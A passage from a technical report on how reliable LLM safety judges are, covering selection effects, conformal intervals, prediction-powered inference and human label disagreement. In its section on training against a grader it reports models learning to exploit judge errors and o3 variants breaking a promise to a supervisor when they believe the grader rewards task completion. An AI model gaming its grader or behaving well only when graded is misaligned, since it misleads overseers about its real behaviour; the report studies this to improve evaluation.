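This effect can be strong. In an invented example, two judges each wrongly flag 50 of 1,000 harmless answers, and 30 of these are the same. The second judge is right on 95% of all 1,000, but on only 40% of the 50 that the first judge flagged. If it also catches 80% of harmful answers, its accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers is 87.5% when the harmless ones are drawn from all 1,000, and 60% when they are drawn only from those 50.

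Judges look much more accurate on answers that weren't filtered this way. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), a dedicated safety classifier was tested on 596 human-labeled answers from HarmBench's validation set. It caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, with a precision of 83.5%. The two studies also differ in their attacks and systems, so the filtering doesn't explain the entire gap. The near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is a good reason for caution when counting flagged answers after a long search, but it isn't a measure of how accurate safety judges are in general.

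The paper's proposed remedy also has a selection effect. The researchers kept the 41 requests on which the judges had been most accurate, and average accuracy rose to 70%. They calculated this figure from the same labels they had used to choose the requests, so accuracy on new answers to those requests would probably be lower.

### Training against a grader

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times. The system produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. If the grader is a language model, answers that score well because of its errors become more common too.

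Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school math problems for two rounds, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model had to answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The table shows the results on 1,319 new problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
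| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |
| Youden's J | 0.31 | 0.06 |

These figures imply that the judge's verdict was right for about 48% of answers before training and 27% afterwards. Error rates from before training would therefore have been badly out of date, even though the judge and the source of the problems had not changed.

Scoring the answers with a different judge is only a partial remedy. Llama 3.1 8B had played no part in the training, yet the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 48% to 57%, and its J fell from 0.27 to 0.08. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that three judges all accepted, a fourth judge accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Training on correct answers instead of verdicts did not inflate the judge's scores, which suggests that the judge-based reward caused the inflation.

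Training against a judge doesn't always inflate its scores. With a larger Gemma model, it did so in three of five training runs. The gap between the judge's score and the true accuracy also can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the first model could reason at length and was right 84% of the time, the gap after training was 9 points, out of a possible 16. Similarly, if 2% of a system's answers are harmful, the judge can understate the harm rate by at most 2 points, but that would be enough for the benchmark to report a rate of zero.

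Zhou reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1% by making it write its own solution first and then compare the answer with that solution. This works for math because the judge can solve the problem and there is one correct answer, but a judge of harm has no such answer to compare with. Even giving the judge the correct answer isn't always enough. In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge was given the correct answers to math problems, yet the scores it gave rose sharply during training while the trained model's test accuracy peaked early.

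#### Systems that follow the grader's preferences

A system can also learn to act on what it believes the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 that came from different stages of reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

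The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The tendency to do what the grader rewards also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though not equally in all.

Højmark and colleagues didn't measure judge errors, and Zhou studied math and code, so neither shows how training a system to score well with a safety judge changes the judge's errors. Together they give a reason to distrust calibration data from before such training. An early system's mistakes don't depend on the judge, but training may remove only the mistakes the judge detects, so the judge would miss a larger share of the harmful answers that remain. The trained system's nonconformity scores would then be larger than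 those in the old calibration set.

Fresh human labels would reveal this change, but not whether a system behaves well only when it expects to be graded. The judge and the human raters could agree that all of such a system's benchmark answers are safe. An accurate interval for those answers would give no information about how the system behaves elsewhere.

### Repeating the selection on the calibration data

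If a fixed rule selects the answers, the developer can apply the same rule to the calibration set. For example, a developer who looks only at answers that the judge rated 4 or higher should compute q from calibration answers rated 4 or higher. In *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2023) tried this on predicted house prices. Ordinary 90% intervals covered the prices of only 61.5% of the selected houses, while intervals calibrated on houses that passed the same selection covered 91.4%.

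Calibrating only on answers the judge rates 4 or higher requires many labels. If 5% of answers score that high, 200 random calibration answers contain about ten usable ones, barely more than the minimum of nine for a 90% interval.

The simple version is exact if the cutoff is fixed in advance or treats calibration and test answers alike. It isn't exact if the rule picks, for example, the 20 highest scores in the test set. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) covers such rules by keeping a calibration answer only if the rule would have selected it after it traded places with the test answer. The guarantee holds for any rule that ignores the order of the calibration examples, as long as the answers were exchangeable before selection.

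When the benchmark keeps the highest-scored of several answers to each prompt, the whole prompt becomes the calibration example:

1. Choose a random set of prompts from the benchmark.
2. Collect as many answers to each prompt as the benchmark does, and let the judge pick one by the same rule.
3. Have people label only the selected answers.
4. Compute q from the judge's errors on those answers.

This takes many judge calls but only one human label per prompt. In the example with ten equally harmful answers, q rises from 1.645σ to about 2.3σ, which restores 90% coverage. The same procedure works for an attack that uses judge feedback if the developer runs the complete attack on each calibration prompt. The attack must treat every prompt the same way, which rules out tuning it on the test prompts first.

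A developer who has labels only for single answers can instead use a wider interval, calibrated for a miss rate of α/N when the judge picks one of N answers. The chance that any of the N intervals misses is then at most α, so the same limit holds for the picked answer's interval. For 90% coverage, this requires at least 99 calibration answers when N is 10 and 99,999 when N is 10,000. Each of the N answers must also be exchangeable with the calibration answers, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the judge's feedback.

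### Labeling the selected answers

The most direct fix is to have people label a random sample of the selected answers to estimate how often the judge is wrong about them. If 22 of 100 sampled answers that the judge flagged prove harmful, the 95% confidence interval for its precision is about 15% to 31%. To estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed, people must also label a random sample of the answers it didn't flag. The next section explains how to calculate a corrected rate from both samples.

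A system trained against a grader also needs new labels. Once training has finished, a random sample of the new system's answers is exchangeable with the rest, so ordinary conformal prediction works again with labels for that sample. Those labels are no longer valid for calibration after another round of training. Selection also occurs when developers compare several versions of a system on a benchmark and release the one with the best judge score. That version's score is probably too favorable, and scoring its new answers to new prompts would give a fairer result.

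### Conformal methods for feedback-dependent data

Some conformal methods keep the old labels and use weights to correct for the selection. The weighted method in the previous section assumes that the test distribution doesn't depend on the calibration labels. This assumption fails if a developer uses human labels to improve a judge, trains a system to score well with that judge, and then uses the same labels to calibrate an interval for the system.

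*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. The paper studies protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones that it predicts will be better. For each possible label of the new example, the method weights each calibration example by how likely the selection procedure would have been to choose it after learning from all the other examples. The coverage guarantee needs the same conditions as ordinary weighting: a stable relationship between inputs and labels, and enough overlap with the original data. The developer must also know or estimate the probability that the procedure selects each input.

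Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the method to repeated rounds of selection. They proved that valid conformal sets exist for any joint distribution with a probability density. Computing them in general requires knowing that density and considering every possible order of the examples, and twenty examples have more than 10¹⁸ orders. A practical approximation uses only the most recent rounds. In simulated protein design, it kept coverage on target for ten rounds while simpler methods fell short, but some of its intervals were infinitely wide. Limiting how strongly the selection procedure favored high predictions kept the intervals finite.

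For language models, the relationship between input and label is again plausibly stable if the input is the full text, but the weights are a serious obstacle because recomputing them exactly would mean retraining the system many times. Fannjiang and colleagues avoid this by setting aside calibration labels that are not used in training, which reduces the problem to ordinary covariate shift. The developer then needs only the probability of each text under the old and the new system, and can get both from the systems themselves.

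Those ratios quickly become too large to use. If training makes each token (a word or word fragment) in an answer 5% more likely on average, a 200-token answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. With 200 calibration answers whose weights average 1, a 90% interval covers the whole rating scale once the new answer's weight exceeds about 22. An attack that searches for a single successful answer usually has no known selection probability, so evaluators can calibrate its results only by repeating the search or labeling what it found.

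## Correcting a benchmark score with human labels from the system under test

A developer can correct a judge's benchmark rate by having people label a random sample of the graded system's own answers. The confidence interval around the corrected rate allows for the judge's errors, whatever caused them. But using the judge often reduces the number of human labels needed by only a little. A correction based on labels for another system's answers can also give a worse comparison between systems than the raw scores.

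### Correcting for known error rates

The oldest correction comes from epidemiology. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues applied it to language-model judges in November 2025. It reverses the formula for the expected flag rate in the first section:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J,

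where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If a judge with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of a system's answers, J is 0.80 and the corrected rate is 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%.

In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and the interval must include the uncertainty in both. Lee and colleagues use this approximate variance for the corrected rate θ:

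[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J².

Here p is the observed rate among n judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labeled. With 5,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval in the example is about 6.25% plus or minus 5.1 points, before small-sample adjustments. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because most answers are harmless. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels, which here works out to about five harmless answers for each harmful one and reduces the margin to 4.1 points.

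Labeling 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would give a margin of 3.4 points. Lee and colleagues found the same disadvantage on real data. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 96% on both to be accurate enough when 5% of answers are harmful, and 99% when 1% are.

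The formula is useful mainly because the labels can come from other systems. The share of harmful answers may differ between the old and new systems, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If they change, the correction can be badly wrong. Suppose specificity is 90% instead of 95% for a new system with the same true rate of 6.25%. The judge then flags 14.7% of its answers, and correcting with the old calibration gives 12.1%, almost twice the true rate.

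A change in sensitivity matters much less in this example. If sensitivity fell from 85% to 75%, the corrected rate would be 5.5%, less than one percentage point too low. When harm is rare, a small change in the false alarm rate affects far more verdicts than a large change in the miss rate.

### Random labels from the same system

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the graded system's answers, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample:

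corrected rate = judge's rate on the benchmark − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample).

The sample is random, so the judge's average error on it is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error on this system. Subtracting that estimate from the judge's score gives an unbiased estimate of the rate that human raters would give. This holds whatever the cause of the errors, whether the judge favors its own model family, scores long answers too low or has trouble with acrostics. Labels from the same system make conformal intervals valid for a similar reason.

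In the report's running example, a judge flags 12% of 5,000 answers. People label 200 of these answers, chosen at random, including 24 that the judge flagged. They find that 9 of the 24 are false alarms and that the judge missed 3 harmful answers.

1. The judge's average error on the sample is (9 − 3)/200, or 3 points too high.
2. The corrected rate is 12% − 3% = 9%.
3. An error is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 12/200 − 0.03² = 0.059.
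4. Dividing by 200 and adding the small sampling variance of the judge's own rate gives a standard error of 1.8 points.
5. The 95% interval is therefore about 5.5% to 12.5%.

People labeled 18 of the 200 answers as harmful. Those labels alone also give 9%, with a margin of about 4 points. Adding this judge only narrows the margin to about 3.5 points, even though it agrees with people on 94% of answers.

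PPI can't reuse labels from another system the way the Rogan-Gladen formula can, because the judge's average error depends on the system's true rate even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report 21% for an old system with a true rate of 20%, an error of 1 point. For a new system with a true rate of 6.25%, it would report 10%, an error of 3.75 points. Subtracting the old system's error from the new system's score would give 9%, which is still 2.75 points too high.

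### How many labels a judge can save

Plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the benchmark − judge's rate on the sample).

With λ = 1 the estimate is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. It is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the developer can choose the λ that gives the smallest variance. With n labeled answers and N others, that λ is the covariance between the human and judge verdicts, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the example, λ is about 0.58 and the margin falls to 2.9 points, as if people had labeled about 370 answers instead of 200. Coverage is guaranteed only as the number of labels grows large, so it can fall short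 in small samples.

Even with the best weight and unlimited answers scored by the judge, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the graded system, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. They also show that no unbiased method can do better with randomly chosen labels. In their experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, larger gains were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

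On a safety benchmark, the graded system's "accuracy" is its share of harmless answers. If 1% of answers are harmful, the limit therefore applies to every judge that agrees with people on at most 99% of answers. Equivalently, it applies whenever at least half of the judge's flags are false alarms. For a judge that does better than chance, ρ² can't exceed its sensitivity times its precision (the share of its flags that are correct).

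This makes the savings very small when harm is rare. If the judge has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1% of answers are harmful, only 15% of its flags are correct and ρ² is about 0.12. Combining 200 human labels with the judge's scores then gives about the same precision as 226 human labels alone. A developer could get a better result by paying for 30 more labels.

Dorner and colleagues also show why a judge that agrees closely with people can still rank systems wrongly. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of answers can be biased by up to 5 points in either direction, and the direction can differ between systems. Without a correction, its scores can reliably rank two systems only if their true rates differ by more than 10 points.

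### Labeling flagged and unflagged answers separately

The limit on savings assumes that people label a random sample of all answers. A developer can instead sample flagged and unflagged answers separately, which also provides the correction for selected answers promised in the previous section:

true rate = share flagged × harmful share of flagged answers + share unflagged × harmful share of unflagged answers.

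If the judge flags 12% of answers, and people find 62 harmful answers in a random sample of 100 flagged ones and 2 in a random sample of 100 unflagged ones, the estimated share of harmful answers is 0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 2%, or 9.2%. The margin is about 2.7 points, slightly smaller than with PPI++, although two harmful answers in the unflagged sample are too few for the usual formula to be accurate. The estimate is valid for any judge because people check random answers from both groups.

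In the example with 1% harmful answers, this design needs about a third as many labels as a random sample to reach the same variance, if the labels are divided in the best way. But this reduction is hard to achieve with few labels. Only about one unflagged answer in 630 is harmful there, so a sample of 130 unflagged answers would usually include no harmful ones. The interval would still have to allow for harmful answers that the sample missed.

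### When the sample contains no harmful answers

If people label 200 random answers and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1.5%, because at that rate a sample of 200 would contain no harmful answers about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, people would have to label about 3,000 random answers and find none harmful. Rare harm limits these direct estimates, as it does conformal sets.

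When the human-labeled sample contains no judge errors, the usual PPI formula gives too narrow an interval because it leaves out the uncertainty about the judge's error rate. Suppose the judge flags 10 of 5,000 answers and agrees with the human labels on all 200 answers in the sample, none of them harmful. The judge's errors on the sample then have a mean and variance of zero, so PPI gives 0.2% plus or minus 0.1 percentage points.

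In such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers, one false alarm and one miss, to the labeled sample. They cancel in the average but give the errors some variance. In this example the margin grows to about 1.4 points, close to the margin that the 200 harmless answers can support. The Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't work with this sample because estimating sensitivity requires at least one harmful answer.

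### Comparisons that share a calibration set

Developers often compare two systems, and they can halve the labeling work by labeling answers from only one. Fiedler tested this shortcut in May 2026 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose answer key supplies the true verdicts. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges read each system's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option.

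A random third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from labels for Qwen's answers only, then applied them to both systems. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, half for each system's answers. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge. The gaps are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

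| Subject | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True gap | Raw judge scores | Shared Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Math | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 (−1.4 to +6.4) | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
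| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 (+5.6 to +12.8) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero, when Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. Mistral Large had rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's, so the raw scores already favored the wrong system, and the correction made the error larger. When two systems share a calibration set, specificity cancels out of the difference, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Here that is −12.7/0.38, or about −33. Dividing by a positive J can't change the sign of the raw gap, so this correction can't fix a comparison that favors the wrong system.

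Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each system removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. In biology with Mistral Large, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, even with twice as many labels. The interval for Gemma's J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, which includes zero, so the judge's verdicts on Gemma might have carried no information. Because the correction divides by J, the estimate is extremely unstable when J could be zero.

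PPI++ works better with a poor judge because its weight λ shrinks toward zero along with J, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In biology, it got the direction of the gap right with both judges, but its intervals missed the true gap in three of the four comparisons (two judges, each with the smaller and the larger set of labels). The estimates were all between +13.3 and +14.9 points.

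Fiedler treats this as a coverage problem caused by low judge quality, but it could plausibly be chance. All four comparisons drew their labels from the same random third of the questions, and with a weak judge the estimates depend mainly on those labels. If Gemma happened to do unusually well on that third, all four estimates would be too high. Repeating the test with many random splits would show whether PPI++ intervals really miss the true score too often.

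The shared correction also failed in math, where the measured difference in J between the systems could have been due to chance. Finding no clear difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration set, particularly when the systems are close. Fiedler also proves that PPI++ has the same problem, because it is unbiased with another system's calibration set only when λ is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

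Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. Estimating these figures requires human labels on answers from every system, so sharing a calibration set avoids much less labeling. On a safety benchmark, estimating sensitivity also requires enough harmful answers from each system.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

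With few labels, an estimate of the judge's error rates can take implausible values and pull the corrected rate with it. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this instability by restricting those error rates to a plausible range:

1. Count the correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct passes in the human-labeled sample.
2. Compute a 75% credible interval for sensitivity and another for the false alarm rate. These are the ranges that hold each value with 75% probability, given the labels and a prior that treats all values as equally likely.
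3. Find the true rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that make all the human and judge verdicts most probable, while keeping the two judge rates inside their intervals.

For the sample of 200 with 9 false alarms and 3 misses, sensitivity would have to be between about 70% and 90%, and the false alarm rate between about 3.5% and 7.5%. More labels narrow these limits.

The method accepts a small bias in return for less variance. Shen and colleagues tested it on the PKU-SafeRLHF data by estimating how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best standard methods, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. When labels were scarce, grouping answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately cut the mean squared error by more than 30% and the typical error by about 16%.

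These gains are modest and don't establish that an interval around the estimate has its stated coverage. If the limits exclude the true error rates, some bias remains however many verdicts the judge adds. Shen and colleagues' theory also covers only error rates fixed in advance, whereas the method takes its limits from the same labels it uses for the estimate. Their analysis does confirm the earlier point that a wrong false alarm rate causes most of the bias when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 5%, a one-point error in the false alarm rate biases the estimate 19 times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity.

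### Small samples

Many evaluations have fewer than 100 examples, and common interval formulas can be inaccurate for samples that small. Arawjo compared methods in simulations and built the best ones into evalstats, a Python package released in September 2026. For a single yes-or-no rate, evalstats uses the Wilson interval from the first section. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every small-sample test. For differences between two systems on the same yes-or-no items, no bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items.

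For judge scores, evalstats applies a version of PPI++ that estimates the weight λ more cautiously when there are few labels. It refuses to report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels per system, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The effective number of labels is

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where N is now the total number of answers, including the n that people labeled. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which increases the effective sample by about half, and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.48, so it passes. The judge with 1% harmful answers, at 0.12, doesn't.

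In a simulated example, a judge scored 60 pairs of answers out of 25 points, and one version of a writing tool appeared 0.08 points worse than the other. The judge favored long answers, and this version wrote shorter ones. After correction with 15 human labels per version, this version was 1.43 points better, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The true difference was 1.5. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83 on a common scale, high enough that many researchers would have trusted the raw scores.

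The package was also close to its target coverage in an automated test of 717,600 analyses. These results depend on people labeling a random sample. When comparing systems on the same prompts, people must label every system's answer to each sampled prompt.

The minimum of 30 labels works better for quality ratings and common outcomes than for rare harm. If people find no harmful answers among 30 labeled answers, the true rate could still be almost 10%, and narrowing that range requires more labels or stronger assumptions.

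### Testing an old calibration on each new system

A developer may prefer to keep an old calibration and use new labels only to check it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a procedure for this:

1. Label a sample of one system's answers and learn a function that converts judge scores into expected reference labels. The function can also use features such as answer length.
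2. Apply it to the judge's scores for each new system.
3. Label a small sample from each new system and test whether the function's average error there is zero.
4. If the test fails, recalibrate on the new system or decline to report an absolute score for it.

The main assumption is that the function's errors on the new system average to zero, even if it is wrong about individual answers. This assumption is weaker than assuming constant sensitivity and specificity, and the labels in step 3 can show when it is false.

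Landesberg and Narayan tested the procedure on five systems with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the results show agreement with a stronger model rather than with people. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw judge scores missed the reference value in all 50 runs, while the calibrated intervals covered it about 95% of the time. With reference labels for 5% of the answers, the procedure ranked 99% of system pairs correctly at one fourteenth the cost of labeling every answer. The check correctly rejected the old calibration for a system instructed to be unhelpful.

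That system was an easy case because its average error was 0.31 on the study's reward scale. A small sample can't reliably detect a subtler change. For the judge in the running example, a test with 200 labels at the 5% level would have about an even chance of detecting an average error of 3.4 points, so passing the test doesn't show that the bias is small enough to ignore. A developer who has those 200 labels can also use them in PPI++ to correct the score and report the remaining uncertainty, which is usually more informative than a pass or a fail.

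Landesberg and Narayan also tried to avoid generating new answers by reweighting an old system's answers to resemble the new system's. The effective sample size was above 80%, which suggested the weights were reliable, but the rankings were close to chance because the old system had rarely produced the kinds of answers that were typical of the new one. Density-ratio weights for conformal intervals have the same problem.

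### Error ranges for red-teaming scans

Automated red-teaming tools send thousands of attacks to a system and report the success rate for each type of attack, usually without human labels. Erez, Hofman and colleagues examined Garak, a widely used open-source tool, in *When Scanners Lie* (March 2026). Their error ranges come from comparing one automated judge with another.

They ran 25 types of attack on three systems and scored about 23,000 answers twice, once with Grok 4.1 and once with Garak's own detectors, most of which look for fixed words or patterns. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers for 22 of the 25 types, and on more than half for six of them. GPT-5.2 then rechecked the answers to those 22 types, using more detailed instructions. Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89% of verdicts, and Garak's detectors agreed with it on 72%.

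Each error range is the attack success rate from Grok's verdicts, plus or minus the share of verdicts on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. If they disagreed on 20% of answers and the success rate was 50%, the range would be 30% to 70%. The widest ranges extended 33 percentage points either way. Like the crude bound on a benchmark mean, the range allows for every disagreement going in the same direction.

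This is a worst-case range for the difference between two judges, with no stated coverage probability and no allowance for sampling error. The developer doesn't need the range for answers that GPT-5.2 has checked, because GPT-5.2's rate is available. The range would be more useful for later scans that use only Grok, if the disagreement rate stays the same for new systems. Erez and colleagues observe that the widths were the same for all three systems and conclude that they depend mainly on the type of attack. They appear to have calculated one disagreement rate per attack type, which would make the widths identical by construction.

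The range also doesn't account for errors in GPT-5.2's verdicts. One of the researchers labeled 200 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 made 10 false alarms and 4 misses. Allowing for those errors would widen the range by up to 7 points on each side on average, and by more for attacks that use encoded text, where the false alarms were concentrated. The 200 labels cover 25 attack types, about eight each, which is too few to correct the success rate of any one type.

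## What the human reference labels can and cannot settle

All the methods so far treat the human label as the correct answer. Shen and colleagues, for instance, define it as the output of an "oracle". Readers of a safety benchmark usually care about harm, however, and the gap between a judge's score and actual harm has two parts:

judge's score − actual harm = (judge's score − reference label) + (reference label − actual harm).

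Prediction intervals and corrected benchmark rates limit only the first part. More labels of the same kind do nothing to reduce the second.

### One rater, three raters or a large panel

When people disagree, a developer has to choose what to use as the reference label. The second column of the table gives the margin of a 90% interval for ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. It assumes that individual ratings vary around the average of a very large panel with a standard deviation of 1 point, that the judge's errors around that average have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that both are normal and independent. The third column is a separate example with yes-or-no verdicts, for an answer that 40% of raters would call harmful.

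| Reference label | Margin around the judge's rating | Chance that the answer counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | ±1.8 points | 40% |
| Average or majority of three raters | ±1.3 points | 35% |
| Average or majority of a very large panel | ±0.8 points | 0% |

The judge is equally good in every row. If a benchmark consisted entirely of such answers, its true rate would be 40%, 35% or 0%, depending on which label is used. All three are legitimate targets, but an interval built for one can fail for another. In this example, a margin calibrated on averages of three ratings, like those in SummEval, would contain a single new rater's rating only 74% of the time.

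People can disagree widely about what is safe. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts also labeled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. Only the experts judged the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%, so the experts' unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher.

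A judge that always matched the crowd's majority would therefore disagree with the experts on a third of these conversations. The experts aren't automatically right, since they also write the company's rating guidelines, whereas Aroyo and colleagues recruited the crowd to represent a range of ages and ethnic groups. The experts and the crowd would probably disagree less about ordinary conversations than about these deliberately difficult ones.

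Two human raters can disagree by more than the sampling error. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a judge labeled 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers, and all three agreed on 90% of them. One person marked 15.3% of the pairs as harmful, the other 9.8% and the judge 15.5%. The judge's rate looks almost unbiased if the first person's labels are the reference, but 5.7 points too high if the second person's are.

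Agreement statistics can hide or exaggerate such differences. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Suppose two raters agree on 98 of 100 answers. Kappa is 0.96 if each rater flags 50 answers, but 0.49 if each flags only two. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore also reports raw agreement.

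This makes it hard to tell whether people find some systems harder to rate. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, was 0.82 for harm ratings of GPT-4o's answers and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Raters may have found Claude's answers more ambiguous, or one rating may have been much more common. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a low alpha but high agreement on another statistic for the same harm ratings.

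### When several ratings are defensible

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, because an answer can have more than one reasonable rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such rating tasks indeterminate. Evaluators usually make raters pick one option, but they could instead ask for every option a rater considers reasonable.

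Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices don't show which other options they would have accepted. The exception is a task with a separate option for each combination of acceptable answers, such as "maybe" for raters who find both yes and no reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

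They then compared five judges on toxic comments from an existing dataset. The raters had made forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often two of the judges agreed with the raters on whether to remove a comment, with a 50% cutoff.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
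|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by agreement with the majority vote in every row, but Mistral Small was a much better judge in the last two. At 40%, a comment passes the cutoff once about one rater in six has called it toxic. The study doesn't show which row is closest to the truth, and the original labels can't show that either.

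Guerdan and colleagues argue that this also undermines PPI, which relies on the same kind of human rating. PPI can still correctly estimate how often raters choose "harmful" when they must pick one label, but the share of answers that most people would accept calling harmful may be higher.

### Conformal coverage when labels contain errors

Human labels also contain plain mistakes. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, asked whether intervals calibrated on labels with errors still contain the correct label. They prove that coverage stays at or above the target in several cases, including these two:

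- **Categories.** Each label has the same chance of being replaced by a random one, and the classifier ranks the possible labels in the right order.
- **Conformalized quantile regression.** The errors are symmetric and independent of the true rating. The true ratings for a given input have a symmetric distribution with one peak, and the two predicted quantiles lie on either side of the median.

Random mistakes in the human labels make the judge look less accurate than it is, which widens the interval. Suppose the judge's errors relative to a careful rating are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the raters' own random errors have the same distribution. Calibrating on the raters' labels instead of careful ratings widens the margin from ±0.82 to ±1.16 points, and the interval contains the careful rating 98% of the time instead of 90%.

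Einbinder and colleagues found the same effect with real labels. They calibrated an image classifier on labels from single annotators, who differed from the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time.

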